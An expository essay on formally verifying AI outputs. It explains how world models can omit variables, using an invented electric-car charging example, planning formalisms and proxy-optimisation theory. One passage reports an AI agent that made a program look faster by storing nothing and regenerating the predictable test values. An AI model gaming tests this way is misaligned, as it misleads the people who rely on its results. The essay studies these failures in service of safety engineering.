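# How formally verified AI outputs affect the world through variables their model leaves out

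## What a proof about an AI output covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written description of how it should behave. Engineers have long applied it to microprocessors, aircraft controllers and medical devices, and several research groups have recently proposed applying it to AI outputs. An AI system may be too complicated for anyone to understand how it works internally, but people could still act on its plan for a power grid or its design for a molecule if a proof showed that the result would be safe.

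A proof about an AI output concerns a mathematical model of the world. A plan can therefore pass every check and still do harm by changing something the model leaves out, such as how closely an operator watches a control screen, what electricity costs, or what people believe.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) presents a general framework for these proofs with three components. The **world model** is a mathematical description of how an AI output affects its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns the states that could follow and their probabilities. The **safety specification** is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The **verifier** is a program that establishes that the output meets the specification in the world model, either by checking a proof or by computing a bound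 on the probability of failure. An output that passes is a verified output.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, for example that a program returns its list in alphabetical order. Physical harm is an outcome, so a specification that covers it needs a world model to describe how outcomes come about. In the formal version of the framework, the specification is a function that takes the AI system's rule for choosing actions and the world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The function cannot include a quantity that the world model has no symbol for.

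*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to build such a system, which Dalrymple calls a gatekeeper. AI systems would help experts write the world model and would search for proofs, which a formally verified proof checker would test. Because the proofs depend on the world model, teams of people would have to audit it. One candidate application is balancing electricity grids.

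### One verification, from schedule to certificate

In an invented example from the same field, a home-care company charges about 500 electric cars overnight from a power line that can safely carry 10 MW. Other customers on the line draw 6 MW. An AI system proposes a charging schedule under which the fleet draws 3.5 MW.

Engineers first write the world model. They divide the night into 32 quarter-hours and state that in each one the load on the line equals the fleet's load plus 6 MW. They then write the specification in the model's vocabulary, requiring that the line's load be at most 10 MW in every quarter-hour. The AI system submits its schedule with a short proof. The fleet never draws more than 3.5 MW, so the line's load never exceeds 9.5 MW, which is below the limit. The verifier checks each step and issues a certificate, and the charging equipment accepts only schedules that carry one.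 If the AI system had proposed 4.2 MW for a single quarter-hour, the statement to prove would have been false, so it could not have had a valid proof.

Nobody has to trust the AI system, because the hard part is finding a proof and the verifier only has to check it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that make bookings and payments. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that sets a budget of 2,000 euros and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Each action must come with a proof, and the checking program writes the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the attempt fails because the hotel has no rating. The hotel then receives a rating of 5, which is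 below the minimum. A 900-euro booking at a hotel rated 8 goes through.

Ciliberto and his co-authors prove that the contract's constraints hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious. The parties must still trust the proof checker, the software around it and the tools' descriptions of the world, which are the world model. The proof covers the hotel's recorded rating, which an appointed AI model derives from photographs and reviews. That rating stays at 8 even if the hotel has since gone downhill.

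A booking and a charging schedule are both **plans**, or sequences of actions that machines or people carry out. They take effect when they are executed, and a verifier can check them one step at a time. A **design** takes effect when somebody builds or runs it, perhaps years later and in places the designer never considered. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two applications of this type: translating computer code into a safer language and screening DNA sequences before synthesis. For the code, their world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. A **message**, such as medical advice, takes effect through whoever reads it. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the reader's situation, so a robust specification of harmless advice would need a very detailed world model.

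One output can take more than one of these routes. If the care company sends its schedule to the network operator, the schedule is a message as well as a plan, and the certificate attached to it is also a message.

### The third criterion and why no proof can establish it

Definition 3.1 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets three criteria. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The world model should include every potential future effect of the AI system and its environment that bears on the specification and, where feasible, conservatively over-approximate those effects.

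A sound over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must allow a move between the corresponding states. A proof about all the model's behaviours then covers all the real ones as well. One way to achieve this is nondeterminism, in which engineers describe part of the world as a set of possible behaviours and the proof must hold for each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human beings because they doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable.

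In the charging example, the engineers could replace the fixed 6 MW with a range of 5 to 6.4 MW. The worst case is then 9.9 MW, and the schedule still passes. If they extend the range to 7 MW, the worst case is 10.5 MW and the schedule fails. The fleet then has to cut its charging to 3 MW, even on nights when the neighbours use only 6 MW. Over-approximation therefore rules out some outputs that would have been safe.

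However, soundness is a relation between the model and the real system, and the verifier has access only to the model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that no reasoning inside a model can establish that the model omits nothing relevant, because that claim is about what lies outside it. Adding detail only raises the same question about the larger model. For example, two towns could have identical lines, fleets, world models and schedules, while the neighbours ignore the fleet in one town and change their habits because of it in the other. The certificate would be the same in both, so nobody could tell from reading it which town they were in.

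*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) lists four claims that developers need to justify about any system: that the requirements match what the customer wants, that the assumptions correctly describe the world, that the specification satisfies the requirements, and that the implementation satisfies the specification. The last two relate one document to another, and formal proof can help a great deal with both. The third criterion belongs with the claim about assumptions, for which developers can only offer evidence of how they arrived at their assumptions and how hard they looked for mistakes.

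Dalrymple and colleagues address a related objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that any strategy for safe AI relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a verified output meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is about 97 per cent for 32 quarter-hour steps and ε = 0.001.

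The reply is good for assumptions that somebody wrote down, but weaker for effects nobody thought of, because the model has no entry for them that an auditor could question. The value of ε also has to come from outside the proof. If engineers estimate it from nights before the schedule came into use, they will learn how accurate the model was without the schedule's effects.

Krentsel and colleagues give one exception, an 8-bit adder, which is a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255. A model can represent all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a proof can settle everything about the sums. Timing, power consumption and heat would each require a larger model. Whether useful technical domains resemble the adder closely enough is disputed.

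### Assumptions that turn out to be false

Software engineers worked on this problem well before anyone proposed verifying AI outputs. Michael Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) separates the machine, which developers build, from the environment where it will operate. The two interact only through shared events and states. For example, a lift's controller can switch on the motor and receive a signal from a sensor in the shaft. The customer wants the lift to arrive at the right floor, which is an event in the environment alone. The controller can bring this about only because the environment has certain properties, such as the car starting to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting.

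Jackson developed these ideas with Pamela Zave, and Zave names their joint paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997) as the mature form of the framework. Its core is a single line:

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions (Jackson's paper uses E), S for the specification of the machine's behaviour, and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S. In the AI framework, W is the world model with its environment assumptions, S describes the verified output, and R, not S, is the safety specification.

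Jackson insists that R must follow with no further knowledge of the environment, so W must contain every assumption about the world that the proof uses. If the proof is correct and the machine behaves as S describes, but R still fails, then something in W must be false.

An aircraft accident shows how this can happen. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's systems permitted it only when weight compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs. The spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft brake, needed the same signal or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg followed nine seconds later at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the aircraft was rolling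 along the ground, but the spoilers and reverse thrust stayed locked and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

| | Warsaw landing | Charging schedule |
|---|---|---|
| W | Weight compresses both shock absorbers exactly when the aircraft is on the ground | Other customers draw 6 MW |
| S | The systems permit reverse thrust exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed | The fleet draws at most 3.5 MW |
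| R | Pilots can use reverse thrust on the ground and never in the air | The line carries at most 10 MW |

The systems did what their designers had specified, so S held. W was false for nine seconds, and R failed. An analysis on the University of Bielefeld's website traces the delay to excess airspeed, which kept the lift high and the load on the landing gear low, and to standing water, which made the tyres slide. The locked braking systems contributed to the accident, but the main cause was that the crew continued the landing in a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit when they could still have aborted it.

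In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Daniel Jackson (2009) tells a simplified version of the accident, in which the lock depends on the rotation of the wheels. He concludes that engineers should state critical properties in terms of the world ("on the ground") rather than signals close to the software. Had they done so here, he argues, they might have examined more carefully the assumption that the signal was equivalent to being on the ground.

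At Warsaw, weather and piloting made the assumption false, and the software played no part. Operating the machine can also make an assumption false. Michael Jackson noted that W has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation, and that operation can change the environment in ways that are very hard to predict, such as by altering traffic patterns or human habits and skills. If engineers predict these changes wrongly, a W that was true when they wrote it later becomes false.

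### How a variable goes missing

An **omitted variable** is a quantity in the world that the output affects but that the world model either lacks or wrongly holds fixed. An **omitted path** is a chain of causes that runs from the output through an omitted variable to a harm. In the charging example, the omitted variables are the attention of the network's operators, the price of electricity, and when other households use power.

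The engineers never represented the first two variables in the model. Suppose the 6 MW figure comes from nights when an operator watched the line and telephoned a cold store to delay its compressors whenever the load climbed. Once the schedule has a certificate, the operator turns to other work. The model hasn't changed, but part of the reason the load stayed at 6 MW is gone. Meanwhile, the electricity supplier, reassured about the line, offers all its customers a cheap rate from midnight. An auditor would find neither variable in the model, however carefully they read it.

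The engineers included household demand in the model but held it constant at 6 MW. People respond to the cheap rate by setting their washing machines and heaters to start at midnight, which raises that demand to 7 MW. The line now carries 10.5 MW, although every car is charging exactly as scheduled. This type of omission is easier to find because the 6 MW figure is in the model, and an auditor can ask what might change it.

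More careful engineers might let the other load vary at random and treat it as independent noise. If it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 6 MW and a standard deviation of 0.15 MW, the probability that it exceeds 6.5 MW, above which the line is overloaded, is about 1 in 2,300 for any quarter-hour. But the model applies the same distribution whatever the fleet does. If the schedule indirectly raises the average to 6.3 MW, the probability becomes about 1 in 11. Records from earlier nights would not reveal the error. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar weakness in road tests of driverless cars. They say a million miles without an intervention suggests a low failure rate, but the estimate may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

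A variable can also be **represented in the model but absent from the specification**. The charging model might track the battery level of every car, while the specification limits only the load on the line. A schedule that leaves a nurse's car nearly empty at six in the morning then passes. In this case W, S and R are all true and the harm occurs anyway, whereas an omitted variable leads to a breach of R by making W false. Even a model that fully met the third criterion would not prevent this harm, because the criterion covers only effects that bear on the specification.

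Krentsel and colleagues call a mismatch between the written requirements and what people want a requirement gap, and a mismatch between the model and the world a model gap. Both occurred in one of their cases, in which an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster because it stored nothing and instead regenerated the predictable test values each time they were requested. The requirements did not include keeping whatever data users supply, which was a requirement gap, and the tests did not include the arbitrary data of real use, which was a model gap.

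The two problems also need different repairs. The engineers can protect the nurse by adding a clause on battery levels, and the same verifier, run on the same model, will then reject the schedule. But before they can protect the line from the cheap midnight rate, somebody has to realise that the rate depends on the schedule, which the verifier cannot reveal.

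## How planning formalisms derive indirect effects

The cheap midnight rate was several steps removed from the charging schedule, and effects like this are hard to list in advance. Automated planning is the field of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Since the 1980s, its researchers have developed ways to compute indirect effects from general laws, so engineers do not have to list them.

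### Preconditions, direct effects and the frame assumption

A planner describes a state as a set of facts, each true or false. Facts that actions can change are called fluents. Planners usually describe actions in the style of STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can take place, an add list of facts it makes true, and a delete list of facts it makes false. For example, plugging in an electric car might have the precondition that the car is in the bay and the bay's cable is free. Its add list would contain "the car is connected", and its delete list would contain "the cable is free".

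The planner assumes that anything on neither list stays the same, which is called the frame assumption. Without it, engineers would have to state that plugging in one car leaves each of the other 499 unchanged, which would take 249,500 statements for the whole fleet. The **frame problem** is how to express compactly what an action leaves unchanged.

The **ramification problem** is how to derive an action's indirect effects, which follow from its direct effects and the laws of the domain. *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* treats finding the facts that must change as the dual of the frame problem, which is how to find the facts that remain true. The **qualification problem** is how to determine when an action can succeed.

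Indirect effects can form long chains. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives an example in which somebody flips a switch, a light goes out, a person trips over a chair in the dark, and the chair falls into a television, which implodes and triggers a fire alarm. The only direct effect is the new position of the switch.

Engineers could in principle write every indirect effect into the description of the action, but the number of descriptions grows quickly. Thielscher considers a switch that belongs to n circuits, each of which also has its own second switch and bulb. Covering every combination takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ descriptions of flipping the shared switch, or about 2.1 million for 20 circuits. A new law could also force engineers to rewrite all of them. Lin (2011), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives an example from programming. In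 a large program it is hard to work out which other pointers change when one pointer's value changes, but all these effects follow from the single law that pointers to the same memory location have the same value.

### A suitcase with two latches

Deriving indirect effects from laws is harder than it looks, and Lin's suitcase became a standard test case. *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) describes it as having two locks and a spring that opens it when both locks are up. At the start, the left lock is down, the right lock is up and the suitcase is closed. If somebody flips the left lock up, the suitcase should spring open.

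The obvious law is a state constraint, which is a formula that holds in every possible state. With s standing for a situation, it reads:

up(left, s) ∧ up(right, s) → open(s)

Suppose the planner has only this constraint and a policy of minimal change. It looks for states that include the direct effect, satisfy the constraint and otherwise differ as little as possible from the previous state. With the left latch up, there are four candidates.

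| Right latch | Suitcase | Constraint satisfied? | Changes besides the left latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | closed | no | none |
| up | open | yes | suitcase |
| down | closed | yes | right latch |
| down | open | yes | right latch and suitcase |

Minimal change gives no reason to prefer either of two candidates that satisfy the constraint with one extra change each. The suitcase opens in one, as it should, while in the other it stays closed and the right latch drops by itself.

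The constraint that the suitcase is open whenever both latches are up doesn't specify what causes what. It is logically equivalent to saying that if the left latch is up and the suitcase is closed, the right latch is down. That is a good rule for drawing conclusions from observations, but the suitcase being closed doesn't cause the right latch to go down. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, makes the same point about a light that is on whenever its switch is closed. That constraint is compatible with the switch controlling the light, the light controlling the switch, a common cause of both, or no causation at all.

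Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, supplied the missing direction with a new predicate. Caused(p, v, s) means that something causes the fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The law of the suitcase becomes a causal rule:

up(left, s) ∧ up(right, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

Lin's method then assumes that nothing has a cause except what the written rules and direct effects provide. It combines this with a general axiom for every fluent F and every action a that is possible in s, where do(a, s) is the situation after the action:

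F(do(a, s)) ↔ Caused(F, true, do(a, s)) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬Caused(F, false, do(a, s))]

In words, a fluent is true after an action if something causes it to be true, or if it was true before and nothing causes it to be false. The only thing that can move the right latch is flipping the right latch, so it stays up when somebody flips the left one. The wrong result disappears. For the suitcase itself, substituting the rules for the latches gives the **successor-state axiom**, which defines the new value of a fluent entirely in terms of the old state and the action:

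open(do(a, s)) ↔ open(s)
∨ [a = flip(left) ∧ ¬up(left, s) ∧ up(right, s)]
∨ [a = flip(right) ∧ up(left, s) ∧ ¬up(right, s)]

So the suitcase is open after an action if it was already open or if the action raised the last latch still down. (This form relies on the state constraint holding in s.) Pushing a latch back down does not close the suitcase, because no rule causes it to close. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) has a modified version in which the suitcase is locked whenever either latch is down, so pushing a latch down locks it. The derivation is correct in both cases, but the engineer has to look at a particular suitcase to find out which set of laws fits it.

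### Minimal change, causal rules and step-by-step propagation

In *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), Ginsberg and Smith proposed a version of minimal change intended for domains too rich for anyone to anticipate every situation. Its appeal is that engineers need to write only the constraints.

For a safety proof, an extra outcome like the falling latch is a fairly mild defect, since at worst it makes the verifier reject a safe plan. Leaving out an outcome that can really happen is worse. The main alternatives to minimal change differ both in the extra outcomes they add and in the possible outcomes they leave out.

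**Causal rules.** McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, use directed rules and a test for candidate states. Let S be the old state, E the direct effects and C the set of rules. A candidate S′ is a possible next state if

S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢<sub>C</sub> L}

The test starts with the facts that are the same in the old state and the candidate, adds the direct effects, and derives everything that follows under the rules. The result must match the candidate exactly. In the candidate where the suitcase opens, the unchanged fact is that the right latch is up. Adding the raised left latch triggers the rule that opens the suitcase, so the candidate passes. In the candidate where the right latch drops, the unchanged fact is that the suitcase is closed. The rules can't derive from this and the raised left latch that the right latch is down, so the candidate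 fails.

McCain and Turner also prove that their test gives the same answers as minimal change when the laws are undirected constraints, so the improvement comes from the direction of the laws.

McCain and Turner's approach also covers some qualifications, because it treats an action as impossible if the action would imply a change that it does not cause. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, had proposed a simpler procedure, which computes the result while ignoring the qualifying constraints and rules the action out if the result violates one. Both methods require someone to decide which constraints produce indirect effects and which block actions. McCain and Turner illustrate this with an emperor who decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. If the second block is yellow and the planner treats the decree as a source of indirect effects, painting the first block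 yellow changes the colour of the second. They therefore treat the decree as a qualification, which makes it impossible to paint the first block yellow.

A real painter could disobey the emperor, and the same difficulty can arise in a safety model. Suppose the charging engineers mistakenly write the 10 MW limit into the world model as a law, when it belongs in the specification. In reality, a schedule that draws 4.2 MW would bring the line to 10.2 MW. If the model treats the limit as a source of indirect effects, the schedule causes the neighbours' load to fall to 5.8 MW or less in the model. If it treats the limit as a qualification, the schedule is impossible to carry out in the model. In either case, the model's outcomes do not include the overload.

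Peter Grünwald objected that the meaning of Lin's predicate is unclear, unlike that of notation in which an intervention sets a variable to a given value. McCain partly defends the predicate in his dissertation, arguing that for prediction and planning it is enough to know the conditions under which a fact has some cause, without knowing which cause. Explanation requires knowing which cause. If one switch controls two lights, then whenever light A is on, something causes light B to be on, but A is not the cause. An engineer who wants to prevent an indirect effect, and not just predict it, needs to know what causes it.

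Thielscher's rules have the form "a change in X causes a change in Y, provided that Z holds". The planner first applies the direct effect, then applies rules one at a time until the state satisfies all the constraints. It keeps a record of the changes so far, because the same intermediate state can need different corrections depending on which change produced it. For example, if a spring prevents two switches from being closed together, closing either one should push the other open.

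Engineers supply the constraints and a list of which fluents can directly influence which others, and a program generates these rules. In the example with n circuits, 4n rules replace the 2ⁿ⁺¹ action descriptions. For 20 circuits, that is 80 rules instead of 2.1 million descriptions.

Propagation can also find outcomes that minimal change misses. In one of Thielscher's circuits, closing switch A lights a bulb through switch B and also powers a relay that opens switch B. A detector turns on if the bulb ever lights, and then stays on. If the relay acts first, the bulb never lights and the detector stays off. If the bulb lights first, it soon goes out, but the detector stays on. Both outcomes are possible. Minimal change rejects the one with the detector on because it includes every change in the other outcome plus one more. McCain and Turner's test rejects it too. Thielscher's method finds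 it, and he proves that his method also finds every outcome theirs does, at least for rules without "or" in their conclusions. If the detector controlled something dangerous, a proof based on minimal change would not cover the danger.

Thielscher suggests informally that a single step should include everything that happens until somebody has a chance to intervene. By that standard, the bulb and the relay belong to one step, while households' responses to a new electricity price belong to a later step and need their own laws.

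### Derived predicates in PDDL

Most modern planners read problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Since 2004, PDDL has supported derived predicates, which are facts that no action changes directly. An engineer defines these predicates in terms of basic facts by writing logical rules called axioms, and the planner works out their values in each state.

In an electricity network, for example, an engineer could define a substation as having power if it is a source, or if a closed breaker connects it to another substation that has power. The engineer then has to list only one effect of opening a breaker, that the breaker is no longer closed, and the planner works out which substations lose power. To list those losses by hand, the engineer would have to consider the position of every other breaker.

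A derived predicate's value depends only on the current basic facts. This works for the suitcase that locks whenever a latch is down. Lin's original suitcase stays open after a latch goes back down, so a derived predicate cannot represent it using the latches alone.

Some planners cannot handle axioms, so it would be convenient to compile the axioms away by translating them into ordinary action effects. Lin's 2011 program does something similar with causal rules for a small, fixed set of objects. To describe stacking block 1 on block 2, the user writes only one direct effect, that block 1 is on block 2. The program adds that block 1 is no longer on the table and that the top of block 2 is no longer clear.

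*In Defense of PDDL Axioms*, by Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, proves that no method can compile away PDDL axioms in general while keeping the growth of both the domain descriptions and the plans polynomial, meaning within some fixed power of the original size. In the worst case, either the description or the plan becomes vastly longer. The paper's experiments also indicate that planners perform better when they handle axioms directly. People checking a world model will usually find a few axioms easier to read than the long list of effects the axioms imply.

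The more recent *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) applies a similar idea to knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Its method derives indirect effects from an ontology, a set of general statements about the categories in the database. Somebody still has to write the ontology, but users do not have to supply causal rules or a list of indirect effects. Stated facts persist until an action deletes them, and a reasoning program derives the rest. A derived fact disappears exactly when every set of facts supporting it has lost a member. If an action's effects contradict the ontology, the method reports the inconsistency rather than silently repairing it.

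### How well language models trace indirect effects

In Dalrymple's proposed programme, AI systems would help experts write world models, so it matters whether these systems can reason about ramifications. Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ActionReasoningBench*, using eight domains from the International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, driving trucks and pointing satellites. They translated the formal descriptions into English and asked the systems what would be true after sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions. They used a logic solver to work out the correct answers.

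The ramification questions added fluents that depend on other fluents, in chains up to four levels deep. For instance, a block is "stable" if it is clear and on the table, and clear if no other block is on top of it. Moving one block can therefore make another block stable, even though the description of the move mentions neither property. Some questions required a true-or-false answer and others a free answer, such as a full list of an object's properties. People graded the free answers.

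| Ramification questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer, 1 action | 0% | 25% |
| Free answer, 10 actions | 0% | 23% |
| Free answer, 19 actions | 0% | 8% |
| True or false, 1 action | 81% | 86% |
| True or false, 10 actions | 57% | 79% |
| True or false, 19 actions | 57% | 71% |

GPT-4o got none of the free-answer questions right. Without the added ramifications, it had scored between 73 and 88 per cent on the same three types of question after a single action. It often left out the indirect effects, although the domain description stated them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it was recalling the original versions of these public domains. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 18.4 per cent overall on the free answers. It identified most of the relevant fluents but had trouble with negated ones, and it sometimes dropped items from its final answer. True-or-false scores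 are less informative because guessing would give about 50 per cent.

These figures come from small samples, and the 18.4 per cent is 7 correct answers out of 38. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The benchmark also measures only part of what a world model's author needs. Handa and colleagues gave the models all the relevant laws and did not let them use outside tools. In practice, engineers can have a solver trace the consequences, using one like the solver that produced the answer key. None of the questions tested the harder job of noticing that a law is missing.

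### Laws that nobody wrote

The methods described here aim to derive the consequences of the laws that engineers wrote down, so they cannot derive an effect that depends on a missing law. Thielscher acknowledges in a footnote that one cannot expect to obtain an indirect effect if nothing in the formal description indicates that it might exist.

Lin's method assumes that the written rules and direct effects cover all causes. If engineers leave out a rule, the model implies that the corresponding cause does not exist, rather than treating it as unknown. The frame assumption then keeps the affected fluent at its old value. A sound over-approximation would instead let a fluent vary wherever its causes are uncertain.

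Suppose the charging engineers had known about the cheap rate. They could have added two causal rules:

schedule_in_force(s) → Caused(cheap_rate, true, s)

cheap_rate(s) → Caused(household_demand_7MW, true, s)

The planner would then derive a load of 10.5 MW from a schedule that draws 3.5 MW, and the verifier would reject the schedule. Neither rule includes the line's limit, and nobody has to notice in advance that the two rules together lead to an overload. These methods are good at finding such connections. But if either rule is missing, household demand stays at 6 MW in the model and the schedule passes.

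Auditors can get some help from the formalism by using a program to list every fluent that no rule or action in the model can change. That list would include the neighbours' demand but not the operator's attention.

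## How much harm an omitted variable can carry

The charging schedule affects many things that the engineers left out of their world model, and most of them, such as the hum of the transformers, don't affect safety. Leaving out a variable becomes dangerous when it is closely tied to what the AI system optimises, or when the system's effect on it feeds back on itself.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

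An AI system usually looks for the output that scores best on some objective, such as the cheapest schedule that passes the verifier. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how harmful this can be when the objective includes only some of the things people value.

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L attributes. A human's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI system, called the robot, receives a proxy objective that rises with each of J < L attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot moves the world continuously through feasible states, and the proxy score eventually approaches its highest feasible level. The model assumes nothing else about how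 the robot works.

If the state settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so it would not have finished optimising.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which utility falls arbitrarily low. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be compact (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. Then, for any u, optimisation ends with utility no higher than u if some attribute outside the proxy has a low enough minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness this guarantee of harm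 fails for some proxy.

The proof takes all the feasible states with utility at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From there, the robot can lower an attribute outside the proxy, raise one inside it and remain feasible, which gives a higher score. The states with the best proxy scores therefore lie outside the set, and a robot that keeps approaching them must eventually let utility fall below u. The argument does not depend on the robot's algorithm, so a better algorithm would not help.

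Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each variable is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, optimising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1.

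The theorem is about objectives. A safety specification can protect an attribute that the objective omits, but not a variable that the world model omits, because the model has no symbol for it. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. That keeps the specification from becoming a proxy of this kind, but the AI system still optimises its task within the specification's limits.

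### The strength of the coupling

Suppose people value √x + √y, but the AI system's model contains only x, and x + y cannot exceed 10. The best state is (5, 5), with a value of 4.47. Optimising x leads to (10, 0), where the value is 3.16.

Most of the loss comes in the last step, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), which lowers the value by 0.84. The first step, from (5, 5) to (6, 4), lowers it by only 0.02. If the world had started at (1, 9), with a value of 4, early results would have been encouraging, because optimisation would have raised the value to 4.47 at (5, 5). The value would then have returned to 4 at (9, 1) before dropping further. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work with other research on limiting how hard a system optimises. In this example, stopping early would avoid most of the loss.

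Now suppose x and y hardly compete, so y falls by only 0.1 for each unit x gains. Starting again from (5, 5), y is still 4.5 when x reaches 10, and the value has risen to 5.28. Even if the AI system continues until y reaches zero, at x = 55, the value is 7.42. The omitted variable ends at its minimum in both cases, but people are worse off only when the coupling is strong.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. When x and y compete one for one, both have a sensitivity of 0.22 at (5, 5), so shifting resources between them would not raise utility. Under the weak coupling, x uses a tenth as much of the resources per unit, and its sensitivity is 2.24.

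Weak coupling is not enough to protect something people cannot do without. Suppose we replace √y with ln y, which falls without limit as y approaches zero. With the same weak coupling, the value starts at 3.85 and rises at first, but it drops to 0.51 by the time y reaches 0.001 and keeps falling. Engineers therefore need to know both how strong the coupling is and how bad the outcome is when the variable reaches its minimum.

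The size of a mistake in the objective is also a poor guide to the harm it can cause. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal worth a large reward M. If the designer mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of M/20, the best policy under that objective can be to stay there indefinitely, because reaching the goal would commit the agent to a long spell in an ordinary state and lower its average reward.

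### Holding other things constant and revising the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot keep every attribute outside the proxy at its starting value. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, which is also the main difficulty for the impact penalties other researchers have designed.

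The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of one attribute to gain a tiny amount of another before the first interval ends. In the worst case, the human's best choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces other attributes only as much as it must to raise those in the proxy. Utility then rises if the human always puts the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, the robot changes the world slowly enough, and the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all equally sensitive.

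Combining the two remedies works better. At each interval the human puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds all the others constant. The process converges to the best feasible state if U is concave and C is convex, meaning that each attribute brings diminishing returns and its marginal cost does not fall as it grows.

In this model, the human knows every attribute and sees the whole state, and the only difficulty is conveying all of this to the robot. Engineers who have never thought of an omitted variable cannot calculate its sensitivity or include it in the next proxy. Regular revision would help them only if something they observe reveals the harm.

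### Feedback and the small-gain theorem

So far the omitted variable has responded once to each change. Suppose instead that the electricity supplier extends its cheap rate to more homes whenever the load at midnight grows. Each MW that the fleet places in a cheap hour then draws a further k MW from other households, and this extra load draws k times as much again. For k between 0 and 1, the total load that the fleet causes is

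3.5 + 3.5k + 3.5k² + … = 3.5/(1 − k) MW

The other customers' original 6 MW leaves room for 4 MW on the line, so the limit holds only for k up to 0.125.

| k | Load caused by the fleet | Load on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 MW | 9.5 MW |
| 0.125 | 4 MW | 10 MW |
| 0.5 | 7 MW | 13 MW |
| 0.9 | 35 MW | 41 MW |

If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the load grows until something outside the calculation stops it. The 1 MW rise in household demand in the earlier example corresponds to a k of about 0.22. With more spare capacity, the line could cope with a higher k, up to 0.25 if the fleet drew 3 MW and up to 0.5 if it drew 2 MW. Measurements of how households respond to prices give some idea of realistic values of k.

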